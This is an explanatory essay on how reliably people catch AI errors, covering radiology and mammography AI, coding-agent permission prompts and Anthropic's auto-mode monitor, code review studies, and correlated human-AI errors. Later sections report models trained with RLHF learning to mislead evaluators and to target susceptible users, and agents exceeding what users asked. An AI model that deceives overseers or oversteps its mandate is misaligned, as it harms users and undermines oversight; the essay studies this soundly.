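Radiologists in a test know that someone is studying them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) instead followed 389 radiologists at an American health system before and after it introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Some rejected half of the AI's alerts while others accepted nearly all, and wide differences remained after five years. Years since medical school didn't predict who rejected more. Women rejected 12% of alerts on average and men 18%. This difference was statistically significant, but it was one of several comparisons.

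A radiologist who rejects many alerts may be careless, or may be the best at recognising false alarms. The records also include how often radiologists opened a preview of the area the AI had marked. Those who opened it for about a quarter of alerts accepted 91% of alerts, while those who rarely opened it and those who opened it most often both accepted 81%. A hospital that used acceptance rates to find weak overseers would therefore confuse radiologists who ignore the AI with those who check it closely.

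Chance also exaggerates these differences. Among the quarter of radiologists who read the fewest scans while the AI was in use, the median was seven scans, and the AI raised an alert on about 11% of scans. A typical member of that group would have seen one alert or none, and a rejection rate based on one alert can only be 0% or 100%. In the busiest quarter, the median was 982 scans, or roughly 105 alerts, which is enough to measure a rejection rate of 16% to within about 7 percentage points. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report the raw rates, which empirical Bayes would bring closer together.

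### What the MASAI trial shows about individual readers

The strongest evidence that AI helps on average comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial with nearly 106,000 women. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists based on a risk score and marked suspicious areas for them, according to Lund University.

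Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group, and specificity was 98.5% in both. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that AI didn't raise the rate by more than 20%, the limit the investigators had set. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) adds that the AI cut the reading workload by 44%.

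Judged by the average, this is a very good result. The radiologists were also screening real patients, which addresses one worry about laboratory studies. But the trial's averages can't show whether every radiologist improved. Sensitivity would still have risen by 6.7 percentage points if radiologists who did 90% of the work had improved by 9 points and the rest had got worse by 14.

The new arrangement may also make individual differences more important. Suppose a weak reader misses half of cancers and a colleague misses a fifth. If their misses are independent and either can call a woman back, the pair misses only a tenth. A patient whose examination is read by the weak reader alone loses that protection. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (2026) found that readers in the English screening programme agreed less often about women who turned out to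 have cancer, which is when a second opinion matters most. The AI partly makes up for the missing reader by marking suspicious areas and sending riskier examinations to two people. The trial's average suggests this works well overall, but detecting a cancer that the AI rates as low risk may now depend on one radiologist.

Identifying weak radiologists from their everyday work would take years. About 8 in every 1,000 women in the AI group had a cancer that screening either found or missed, so a radiologist who reads 5,000 such examinations a year would see about 40 cancers. If the AI misses a fifth of them, the radiologist has eight chances a year to correct it, and some of the failures may not come to light for up to two years. If the radiologist catches half of the AI's misses, a catch rate estimated from one year's record would have a standard error of 18 percentage points. After five years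 the standard error would still be 8 points, and by then the hospital would probably be using a different version of the AI.

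## How often people catch dangerous or faulty output: coding agents and code review

Software is a good place to measure how often people catch dangerous or faulty AI output, because an experimenter can plant a dangerous command in a coding session and know within seconds whether the developer stopped it. A hospital, by comparison, may wait two years to learn that a radiologist missed a cancer. In recent experiments with software, catch rates ranged from about 14% to 60%, depending heavily on what people were checking.

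Developers oversee coding agents through permission prompts and code review. At a permission prompt, the developer usually sees a line or two and decides in seconds, and approving the wrong command can delete a database immediately. Code review happens before a team merges the agent's changes into its main codebase. The reviewer has more to read and more time, can run tests, and can often undo a bad merge later. Doing one job well doesn't make up for doing the other badly, because code review can't restore a deleted database, and a bug can get through even if every command was harmless.

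### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

Anthropic compared auto mode, its automatic check, with people before making it the default in Claude Code. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it.

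Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including nearly all of those the testers blocked. With this many testers, the human rate is unlikely to be off by more than about 2 percentage points due to chance.

Auto mode's rate stayed flat over a session, while the testers' fell from about 17% to about 5%. Fatigue may not explain all of the decline. People who rush through prompts see more of them, so the testers who had already answered 50 may have been hastier from the start. Choosing the moment for the dangerous prompt at random would help to rule this out, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did so.

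### How far the result carries over to real work

The catch rate in practice could be higher or lower than 13.6%, though it would have to be more than six times as high to match auto mode's. The testers had little to lose, and a developer whose own work is at risk would probably look harder, and would know better which folders matter. But the commands may also have been easier to catch than in practice, because the testers knew they were being evaluated and the commands were clearly dangerous, while an agent's real mistakes often look like sensible steps.

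Anthropic also sells the product and reported the results itself. A company that has tuned a classifier knows what sort of command it blocks, and could unintentionally favour such commands in a test. Anthropic also benefits when agents run longer without interruption. It says that, among its business customers, users of auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. An independent repeat, with commands chosen by outsiders, would be more convincing.

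The published results also leave out how many harmless commands the testers and auto mode blocked during the study. This matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

In real use, people seem to take some decisions more seriously than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3% of its permission prompts. A plan can determine the next hour's work, so it is worth reading. But neither figure measures how often people catch dangerous or faulty output. People may reject a plan simply because they want something else, and if one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect overseer would approve 99.9% of prompts.

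### What auto mode catches and misses

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the check allows edits to files inside the project and actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. A language model judges the rest. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. A quick first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass reconsiders them. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the developer starts getting permission prompts again.

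The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 from Anthropic employees' everyday work. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

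Those 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they leave out any that nobody noticed. With so few actions, the true miss rate could also be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. That range includes 20%, the most a check could miss for the system in the worked example to pass without overseers.

Anthropic has since strengthened the check. In a test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the check's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% after the changes. Those attacks were more malicious than the mistakes an agent would normally make, so the 7% doesn't replace the 17%.

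Anthropic compared auto mode with an average user, so a careful developer could still be less safe after switching to it. If someone who catches 95% of dangerous commands relies instead on a check that catches 89%, the miss rate rises from 5% to 11%. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully, and still advises them to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Developers can switch back to manual approval, so the new default doesn't force the most careful ones to accept a worse safeguard.

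### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated how severe the harm in each session was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for it. A 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

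Unlike the testers, these developers had real work at stake, but Anthropic didn't assign them to the two modes at random. Auto mode was still optional at the time, and developers doing riskier work may have kept manual approval. Some users of manual approval had also set rules that let many commands run without a prompt, so some of the harmful commands may have run without anyone seeing them.

Comparing only flagged sessions can also mislead, because the safety systems may flag one mode more often than the other. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, and serious harm occurs in 24 of them. If the safety systems flag 381 manual sessions, including those 24, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm is 6.3%. If they flag 1,000 auto mode sessions, again including the 24, perhaps because blocked commands look suspicious, the share is 2.4%. Auto mode would then look much safer even though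 the two were equally safe. Comparing all sessions, or a random sample of them, would avoid this.

The comparison may also understate auto mode's advantage. Auto mode lets agents work for longer, so its sessions probably contain more actions, and an equal harm rate per session would then mean a lower rate per action. The real-session data are consistent with the experiment but add only modest support.

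### People without a software background

People can do much better than Anthropic's testers when they have fewer prompts to read and can understand them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 Americans from outside the software industry who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those.

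The task was easier in several ways. The prompts described each action in plain language, problems were common, and the whole study took about 11 minutes. Approving actions was also the participants' main job, whereas Anthropic's testers had coding to do. In Parasuraman and colleagues' flight experiment, people likewise monitored well when they had nothing else to do.

Some of the actions were also matters of taste. Of the 34 people who approved everything by hand, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. An unnecessary phone call does little harm, so the share of actions that got through (40%) overstates the danger.

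Giving people fewer prompts didn't help in this study. For another group, a model approved eight harmless actions automatically and left ten for the participants, including all seven that went too far. They blocked about 54% of those seven. A third group wrote rules in advance and blocked only about 40%. They had told the assistant to ask first for most types of action, and they usually said yes when it asked. The sessions were too short to show what fewer prompts would do for someone who faces hundreds a day.

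### Checking code that an agent has written

A developer who reviews an agent's code has to find errors that may not be visible in any single line. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked on six Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained an error that made the automatic tests fail, and in the remaining two it contained a hidden defect that passed them. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

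Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. It rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions performed. People who use real agents rarely get such feedback, so the first-round rate may be closer to ordinary practice.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the code. These figures therefore don't show that requiring everyone to spend five more minutes would lead them to catch the defects they missed.

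Complex code makes wrong changes easier to accept. In *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) had 385 people review a set of changes and decide whether to accept a proposed revision. Some saw simple code and others complex code. The revision was labeled as written by a human or an AI, and the researchers controlled whether it was correct.

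People accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. Singh and colleagues found no statistically supported evidence that telling reviewers a change came from an AI makes them check it more carefully. This doesn't prove that labels never matter, but a company shouldn't count on a label as a safeguard.

### When an AI reviews the code first

Companies also use AI to review code, which leaves a human reviewer to notice what the AI has missed. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. The developers wrote a third of the reviews from scratch and started another third from a review written by ChatGPT. For the rest, they started from a review that listed every planted problem, which the researchers had written themselves but presented as automatically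 generated.

| Starting point | Planted problems in the final review (median) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 50% | 42 minutes |
| ChatGPT's review | 50% | 56 minutes |
| A review listing every planted problem | 100% | 57 minutes |

ChatGPT's reviews covered 42% of the planted problems on average, so the developers who received them reported few others. If these developers had searched as well as those without a review, and had missed problems independently of ChatGPT, they would have found about 71%. Instead, they tended to comment on the lines ChatGPT had already marked. They kept 89% of the issues it raised, which included many minor ones.

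None of the differences in time was statistically significant, and Tufano and colleagues warn that the study may have been too small to detect some real effects. The study used ChatGPT with GPT-4, which is far weaker than today's models. A better AI reviewer would mention more of the problems, but people might still not look for problems beyond its list. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing developers the AI's review only after they have finished their own.

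Most of the planted problems made the code harder to maintain rather than making it do the wrong thing, so the 50% catch rate doesn't measure how often developers catch dangerous errors. Still, developers found every planted problem in only 12 of the 48 reviews where they didn't receive the full list.

### What review records can and can't reveal

The pattern seems different in real projects, where developers turn down most of what AI reviewers suggest. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes suggested by AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those suggested by human reviewers.

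Developers may have ignored many of the other 83% of suggestions without carefully examining them. At least 85% of the conversations that an AI reviewer started ended after its first comment, with no reply. A suggestion that everyone ignores doesn't enter the code, whereas a developer who ignores a permission prompt leaves the agent waiting. Low adoption of suggestions and high approval of prompts could therefore both come from people doing whatever takes the least effort.

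Zhong and colleagues also examined 383 AI suggestions that received a reply but weren't adopted, and found that 28.7% were incorrect. Developers caught these, but calculating a catch rate also requires the number of incorrect suggestions they adopted, which the study didn't measure. Developers who rejected 29 incorrect suggestions would have caught nearly all of them if they adopted only one other, but just half if they adopted another 29.

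Only 6,519 of the conversations, about 2%, began with a human reviewing code from an identified agent. The true share may be higher, since people also submit AI-written code under their own names. The 6,519 conversations contained 11.8% more comments than reviews of human-written code. The extra comments might reflect closer scrutiny or difficulty working with the agent. In one case a reviewer spent several comments establishing that an agent couldn't create the pull request it had offered to create.

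When developers adopted AI suggestions, the code became more complex on average, while human suggestions made it simpler. The changes were tiny, but Singh and colleagues' result suggests that if they accumulate, later errors will be harder to catch.

### How much individual reviewers differ

Most of these experiments gave each person too few chances to show whether some people are much worse than others.

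| Study | What people had to catch | Share caught | Chances per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A dangerous command | 13.6% | 1 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Hidden defects in an agent's code | 39% | 2 |
| Tufano and colleagues, no AI review | Planted problems in a program | 50% (median) | 1 to 7 |
| Yan, every action approved by hand | Actions beyond the user's request | 60% | 7 |

Like the controllability test for drivers, Anthropic's study can't show whether every tester had the same 13.6% chance of blocking the command, or whether a few testers would always block such commands and the rest never would. Yan gave people enough chances to reveal large differences between them, but compared permission designs and actions rather than individuals.

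Developers report different habits when a coding agent asks for permission. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle these requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skim them, and 21% approve them by default. Most also said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. These answers make it plausible that catch rates vary a lot, but people who say they read carefully may still miss things.

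Programming skill probably matters in code review. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners dealt with 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers with 39% and advanced programmers with 57%. The difference was statistically significant, but the experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so a company can't assume frequent users are its best overseers.

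Two chances per person are enough to estimate the spread if there are many people. When both errors are equally hard to catch,

share of people who catch both = (average catch rate)² + variance of people's catch rates.

Of the 35 people with results for both hidden defects, 16 caught exactly one, which implies that six caught both and 13 caught neither. Their average catch rate was 40%, so if they were all equally good, 16% should have caught both. The actual share was 17%, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points in individual catch rates. With so few people, the true figure could be anywhere from zero, meaning everyone is equally good, to about 30. The defects also varied in difficulty, which makes the estimate rougher.

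Anthropic could learn much more by testing the same 1,053 people again with another dangerous command. About 19 would block both commands if all testers were equally likely to block each one, compared with 143 if the same people always blocked them. The company would have to avoid telling testers about the first command, since anyone who knew about it would be watching for the next.

For permission prompts, however, the average catch rate was so low that it may matter little whether the standard assumes average overseers or the weakest ones. With a limit of 0.2 harms per 1,000 actions, a catch rate of 13.6% would allow the AI 0.23 harmful errors per 1,000, compared with 0.2 if people caught nothing. The limit under the weakest overseers must lie between those figures. For code review, the average catch rate of 39% would allow 0.33 harmful errors per 1,000, but the limit under the weakest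 reviewers would be only 0.2 if they catch nothing. An AI that made 0.3 harmful errors per 1,000 actions would meet the standard with average reviewers but might fail it with the weakest, depending on how much reviewers differ.

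## Whether people miss the same errors the AI makes

In most of the software experiments, the investigators chose the errors that people had to catch. At work, overseers face the errors the AI makes, and people may be especially bad at catching those. For example, a mammogram that is hard for software to read may also be hard for a radiologist. A maker that multiplies the AI's error rate by people's miss rate can therefore get the harm rate badly wrong, even if it measured both accurately.

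### Why two averages aren't enough

Suppose all overseers are equally good, but some cases are harder than others. The figures below are invented, and the bottom row weights each kind of case by its share of all cases.

| Cases | Share of actions | AI's harmful errors per 1,000 actions | Share of errors overseers would miss | Harms per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.5 | 5% | 0.025 |
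| Hard | 10% | 5.5 | 80% | 4.4 |
| All | 100% | 1 | 12.5% | 0.46 |

The averages match those in the original worked example, and multiplying them gives 0.125 harms per 1,000 actions, below the limit of 0.2. The true rate is 0.46, more than twice the limit, because most of the AI's errors occur in the cases where people miss errors most often.

To see where the difference comes from, let *e*(*x*) be the AI's error rate on case *x* and *m*(*x*) the share of errors that overseers would miss on that case. Their averages over all cases are *ē* and *m̄*. Each case differs from those averages by some amount, so

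*e*(*x*) = *ē* + *d*(*x*) and *m*(*x*) = *m̄* + *f*(*x*).

The harm rate on case *x* is *e*(*x*) × *m*(*x*), which multiplies out to

*ē* *m̄* + *ē* *f*(*x*) + *m̄* *d*(*x*) + *d*(*x*) *f*(*x*).

The differences *d*(*x*) and *f*(*x*) each average to zero over all cases, so the two middle terms disappear from the average:

average harm rate = *ē* × *m̄* + average of *d*(*x*) *f*(*x*).

The last term is the covariance of the error rate and the miss rate. It is positive if the AI tends to make more errors where people miss a larger share of them, and negative if it tends to make more where people miss a smaller share. In the example it is about 0.34. An AI that made 1.1 errors per 1,000 actions on easy cases and 0.1 on hard ones would have the same average error rate but cause only about 0.06 harms per 1,000 actions.

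The harm-rate formula still holds, because its miss rate is the share of the AI's own errors that get through, which is 46% here. An investigator who planted errors evenly across all cases would find a miss rate of 12.5%, which is the wrong figure to use in the formula.

### Where the formula comes from

This reasoning comes from software reliability. Engineers hoped to make critical programs safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program, so that one version could work where another failed. If two versions each failed on one input in 1,000 and the failures were independent, both would fail on only one input in a million.

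*A theoretical basis for the analysis of multiversion software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) gives a theory of why that calculation is too optimistic. Even teams that never communicate tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. If both teams work in the same way, the covariance becomes the variance of the inputs' difficulty, which can't be negative. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an artificial example in which a randomly chosen version fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, a pair would fail together on 0.0034% of inputs, but the actual rate is 0.37%, about 110 times as high.

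A second version can still help a great deal. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which programmers wrote 27 versions of a program and investigators ran a million tests. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even so, taking the majority output of three versions was on average about ten times as reliable as using a single version.

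*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to teams that use different methods. The general formula then contains a covariance, which can be negative if each method works best where the other is weak. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system without measuring it. People and AI systems presumably differ more than two teams of programmers do, which is a reason to hope that their errors overlap less, but this also shouldn't be assumed without measurement.

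*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applies the idea to a person who reads mammograms with the help of software. In its illustrative figures, the reader misses 18.9% of cancers. Making the software fail a tenth as often on easy cancers lowers that rate only to 18.7%, because readers do about equally well on those whether or not the software marks them. The same improvement on difficult cancers, which are a ninth as common, lowers it to 17.1%. To reduce harm, a maker should therefore look first at the errors that people don't correct, even if other errors are more common.

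### Two checks on the same commands

The formula also applies to two checks on the same action, with the miss rate of each check in place of *e* and *m*. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers provides enough data to try this. Auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that testers approved, and testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The other counts can be found by subtraction.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
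|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked 14.6% of the commands that auto mode caught, but only 5.2% of those it missed. Anthropic doesn't report these rates, which are calculated from its counts. If the two checks had been independent, testers would have blocked about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, instead of 6.

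If every command were a separate trial, a shortfall this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If there were only a dozen, most of auto mode's misses might involve one or two commands that also looked harmless to people, and another set of commands could give a different result.

The overlap made little difference to the total because the testers caught so few commands. A system with both checks would let through 10.4% of the dangerous commands, compared with 9.5% if the checks' errors were independent. The overlap would matter more with better overseers. Suppose developers blocked 60% of dangerous commands overall. If their rate fell by the same proportion as the testers' did on the commands that auto mode missed, they would block only 23% of those. The two checks together would then let through about 8.5%, almost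 twice the 4.4% expected if the errors were independent.

A larger study also found that people and AI make overlapping errors. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, which included factual questions and plans that an AI agent might carry out unsafely. The most common answer among three people working without AI was right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22% of the items, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent.

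The errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini overlapped even more, with a correlation of 0.60 compared with 0.41 between people and a model. A person can therefore add something that a second AI can't, though less than people's average accuracy suggests. Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which both people and models often fail, so the overlap may be different in routine work.

### When the AI's answer influences the overseer

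Errors can overlap because the same cases are hard for everyone or because people follow the AI. The comparison between testers and auto mode probably reflects only shared difficulty, since the testers were answering ordinary permission prompts. Shi and colleagues found that, on the items Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% when Sonnet offered them three possible answers. Another form of help, from Gemini, produced a similar fall.

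On items the models got right, people did better with help, so their overall accuracy barely changed. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't show that the help caused the differences.

Influence and difficulty are easier to separate in mammography. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examined what readers do when software that marks suspicious areas fails to mark a cancer. The earlier trial with 50 readers, which Povyakalo and colleagues later reanalysed, contained too few such failures, so the study used 60 new cases, 30 of them with cancer. The software had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, marked only the wrong places on 11, and left 9 unmarked. Twenty readers saw the cases with the software's marks, and 19 others saw them without.

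| Cancers | Recalled by readers without marks | Recalled by readers with marks |
|---|---|---|
| Software marked the cancer | 90% | 81% |
| Software marked only other areas | 66% | 53% |
| Software marked nothing | 46% | 21% |

The column for readers without marks shows that people and the software had difficulty with the same cancers. These readers never saw the software's output, yet they recalled the cancers it had marked at twice the rate of those it had left unmarked. For readers who did see the output, the marks, or their absence, seem to have made the problem worse.

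Weighting the rows by the number of cancers shows how much each effect contributes. Readers without marks missed 32% of all the cancers and 43% of the 20 that the software failed on. Readers with marks missed 61% of those 20. A safety assessment that used the 32% figure would therefore understate by almost half how often readers fail to correct the software.

Six of the cancers were probably impossible to see on the images. With those excluded, readers working alone recalled 54% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 33% for readers with the software. The difference remains, but it is based on only five unmarked cancers. Alberdi and colleagues didn't assign readers to the two groups at random. But 12 of the 20 readers with the software were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it, so a lack of qualifications probably doesn't explain the software group's lower scores.

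Readers may have treated the absence of marks as a sign of health. They had some reason to, because the software marked most healthy cases, so a blank image carried some information. On healthy cases with no marks, readers with the software did significantly better than those without it. Readers also knew from the earlier trial that the software usually found cancers, and nobody told them it would miss two-thirds of the cancers this time. Radiologists who often saw the software fail might learn to rely on it less.

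Newer systems that include explanations with their outputs haven't solved the problem. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a mammography study in which about one in five manipulated cases led to a biased decision, even when heatmaps showed which areas had influenced the AI.

### How training can create the overlap

Training can also concentrate an AI's errors where people miss them. Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the original model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. This discourages the errors that raters notice, but an error that raters approve earns the same reward as a correct answer.

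Suppose a model makes 1,000 harmful errors, of which people would catch 900. If training removes 90% of the errors people would catch and none of the others, 190 remain. The error rate has fallen by 81%, but people still miss the same 100 errors, so the miss rate has risen from 10% to 53%. A developer who multiplied the new error rate by the old miss rate would expect people to miss only 19 errors.

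The model might also learn to make its remaining errors more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two tasks. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and 35 people had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. The table shows how often people accepted wrong output, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

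| Task and training signal | Accepted before training | Accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, predicted ratings of such answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy. If the error rate stays the same and the miss rate rises from 29.6% to 47.9%, about 1.6 times as many errors get through. Evaluators who judged programs spent slightly longer on output from the trained model, so a drop in effort doesn't explain the increase. The increase was also widespread, with between 71% and 90% of evaluators making more mistakes after training, depending on the task and training signal.

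Wrong programs became harder to catch after training. Before it, they typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, some passed every test evaluators wrote, even though they failed many of the more thorough tests. The trained model also wrote code that was harder to follow and contained fewer of the obvious faults evaluators looked for first. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed training signal caused the problem.

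The study used small models. The evaluators had three minutes, which isn't enough to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 4,000 words), so they had to depend heavily on the model's argument. People with more time might do better. The programming model learned from two simple tests instead of human ratings. Wen and colleagues chose these tests because the results resembled people's judgments.

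### When training singles out susceptible people

A model usually has no information about individual paid raters, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many of them share. When feedback comes from users, the model may have information about each of them and could exploit individual weaknesses too. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3 to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. Some of these users asked for help with problems such as drinking or gambling, and the researchers made a fraction of them likely to reward harmful encouragement.

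Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding conventional safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved scores on the standard tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in a ticket-booking task the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead talked users out of booking.

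Language models produced the users' profiles and ratings in this experiment, and no real people took part. Most profiles of susceptible users described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that the model still learned to target these users when their profiles differed in other ways, but real people may be harder to identify or less willing to reward bad advice. The experiment shows that training can teach a model to target susceptible users if it can recognise them from the information it has, but not how often this happens in commercial products.

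The users were also seeking advice rather than overseeing an AI's actions. A similar process might lead a coding agent to propose riskier commands to developers who approve everything, but Williams and colleagues didn't test that.

If an AI targeted susceptible overseers, its error rate would covary with the miss rate across overseers instead of across cases. Suppose that 2% of overseers miss every error and the rest miss 5%, so the average miss rate is 6.9%. If the AI makes a harmful error in half of its actions with the susceptible 2% and none with anyone else, its average error rate is 10 per 1,000 actions. Multiplying the averages gives 0.69 harms per 1,000 actions, but the true figure is 10 because the targeted overseers miss every error.

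### What this means for tests on attentive people

Attentive testers would find no errors in that example, because the AI makes none with them. A random sample of users would be better but might still be too small, since a sample of 50 has a 36% chance of including nobody from the susceptible 2%. A maker that trains on user feedback therefore needs to test the AI deliberately with the kinds of users it might exploit.

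Overlap across cases can make the average too favourable even if the testers are representative of the real overseers. In the earlier planted-error test, 70 of 100 overseers stopped the error, and a regulator might cautiously allow the AI 0.53 harmful errors per 1,000 actions. If overseers stop only 40% of the errors the AI makes, the harm rate would be 0.32 per 1,000 actions, well above the limit of 0.2. Testing more people would make the 70% estimate more precise but would not reveal the overlap.

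A better test would use the AI's own errors. The AI's maker could have experts examine a random sample of the AI's output without time pressure, then slip the errors they find into other overseers' ordinary work. The overseers should see the errors with whatever marks or explanations the AI would normally give, because those can affect the miss rate. The maker would need to repeat the test after retraining the AI, because retraining may remove mainly the errors that people notice.

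Experts may be able to help choose which errors to test. Alberdi and colleagues asked six experienced readers to estimate how many of their colleagues would recall each cancer, and the estimates correlated at 0.84 with the number who did. But these experts knew where each cancer was. No test of this kind can include an error that the experts miss, so even a miss rate measured on the AI's own errors may be too low.

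A regulator that assumes overseers catch no errors avoids this problem, because a miss rate of 1 in every case cannot covary with anything. The regulator still has to consider whether an automatic check misses the same errors the AI makes. The overlap between Sonnet and Gemini suggests that using a model from a different company may not be enough to prevent this.

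## What crash records can show about supervised driving

A crash rate avoids the problem of overlapping errors because it reflects both the AI's errors and the driver's failures to catch them. If a car steers toward a barrier and the driver doesn't stop it, the crash is included in the rate, so nobody has to estimate the AI's error rate and the driver's miss rate separately. To apply the average standard to Level 2 driving, a regulator needs to know the crash rate per mile with the system on, and what it would be for the same drivers on the same roads with the system off.

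The main public records in the United States don't give comparable crash rates for driving with the system on and with it off. Insurance claims don't show whether the system was on. Carmakers' reports to the government cover crashes that happened with it on, but not the miles people drove without crashing. Carmakers' own statistics give crashes per mile, but usually for two very different kinds of driving.

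### Nissans and BMWs with and without the system

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), compared cars of the same models with and without partial automation (Level 2). The cars were Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019, some of which had ProPILOT Assist, and BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017, some of which had Driving Assistant Plus. Many of the cars without Level 2 had emergency features that act only when a crash is close, such as automatic emergency braking, which stops the car before it hits something, and lane departure prevention, which steers it back when it drifts. The comparison is therefore most useful for finding out whether Level 2 makes cars any safer than those features already do.

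HLDI looked at insurance claims for damage to other people's vehicles. According to IIHS (2024), Rogues with collision warnings and emergency braking had 8% fewer such claims than Rogues without them, and ProPILOT Assist brought no further reduction. For the BMWs and Minis, the reduction was 13% with warnings and emergency braking, and 25% with adaptive cruise control as well. Driving Assistant Plus brought no statistically significant further reduction. The increase from 13% to 25% may not be due to cruise control, because BMW also gave the cars that had it a better braking system. HLDI's insurers cover 85% of private passenger vehicles in the country, but their claims include many low-speed bumps, so a benefit on highways would be hard to see.

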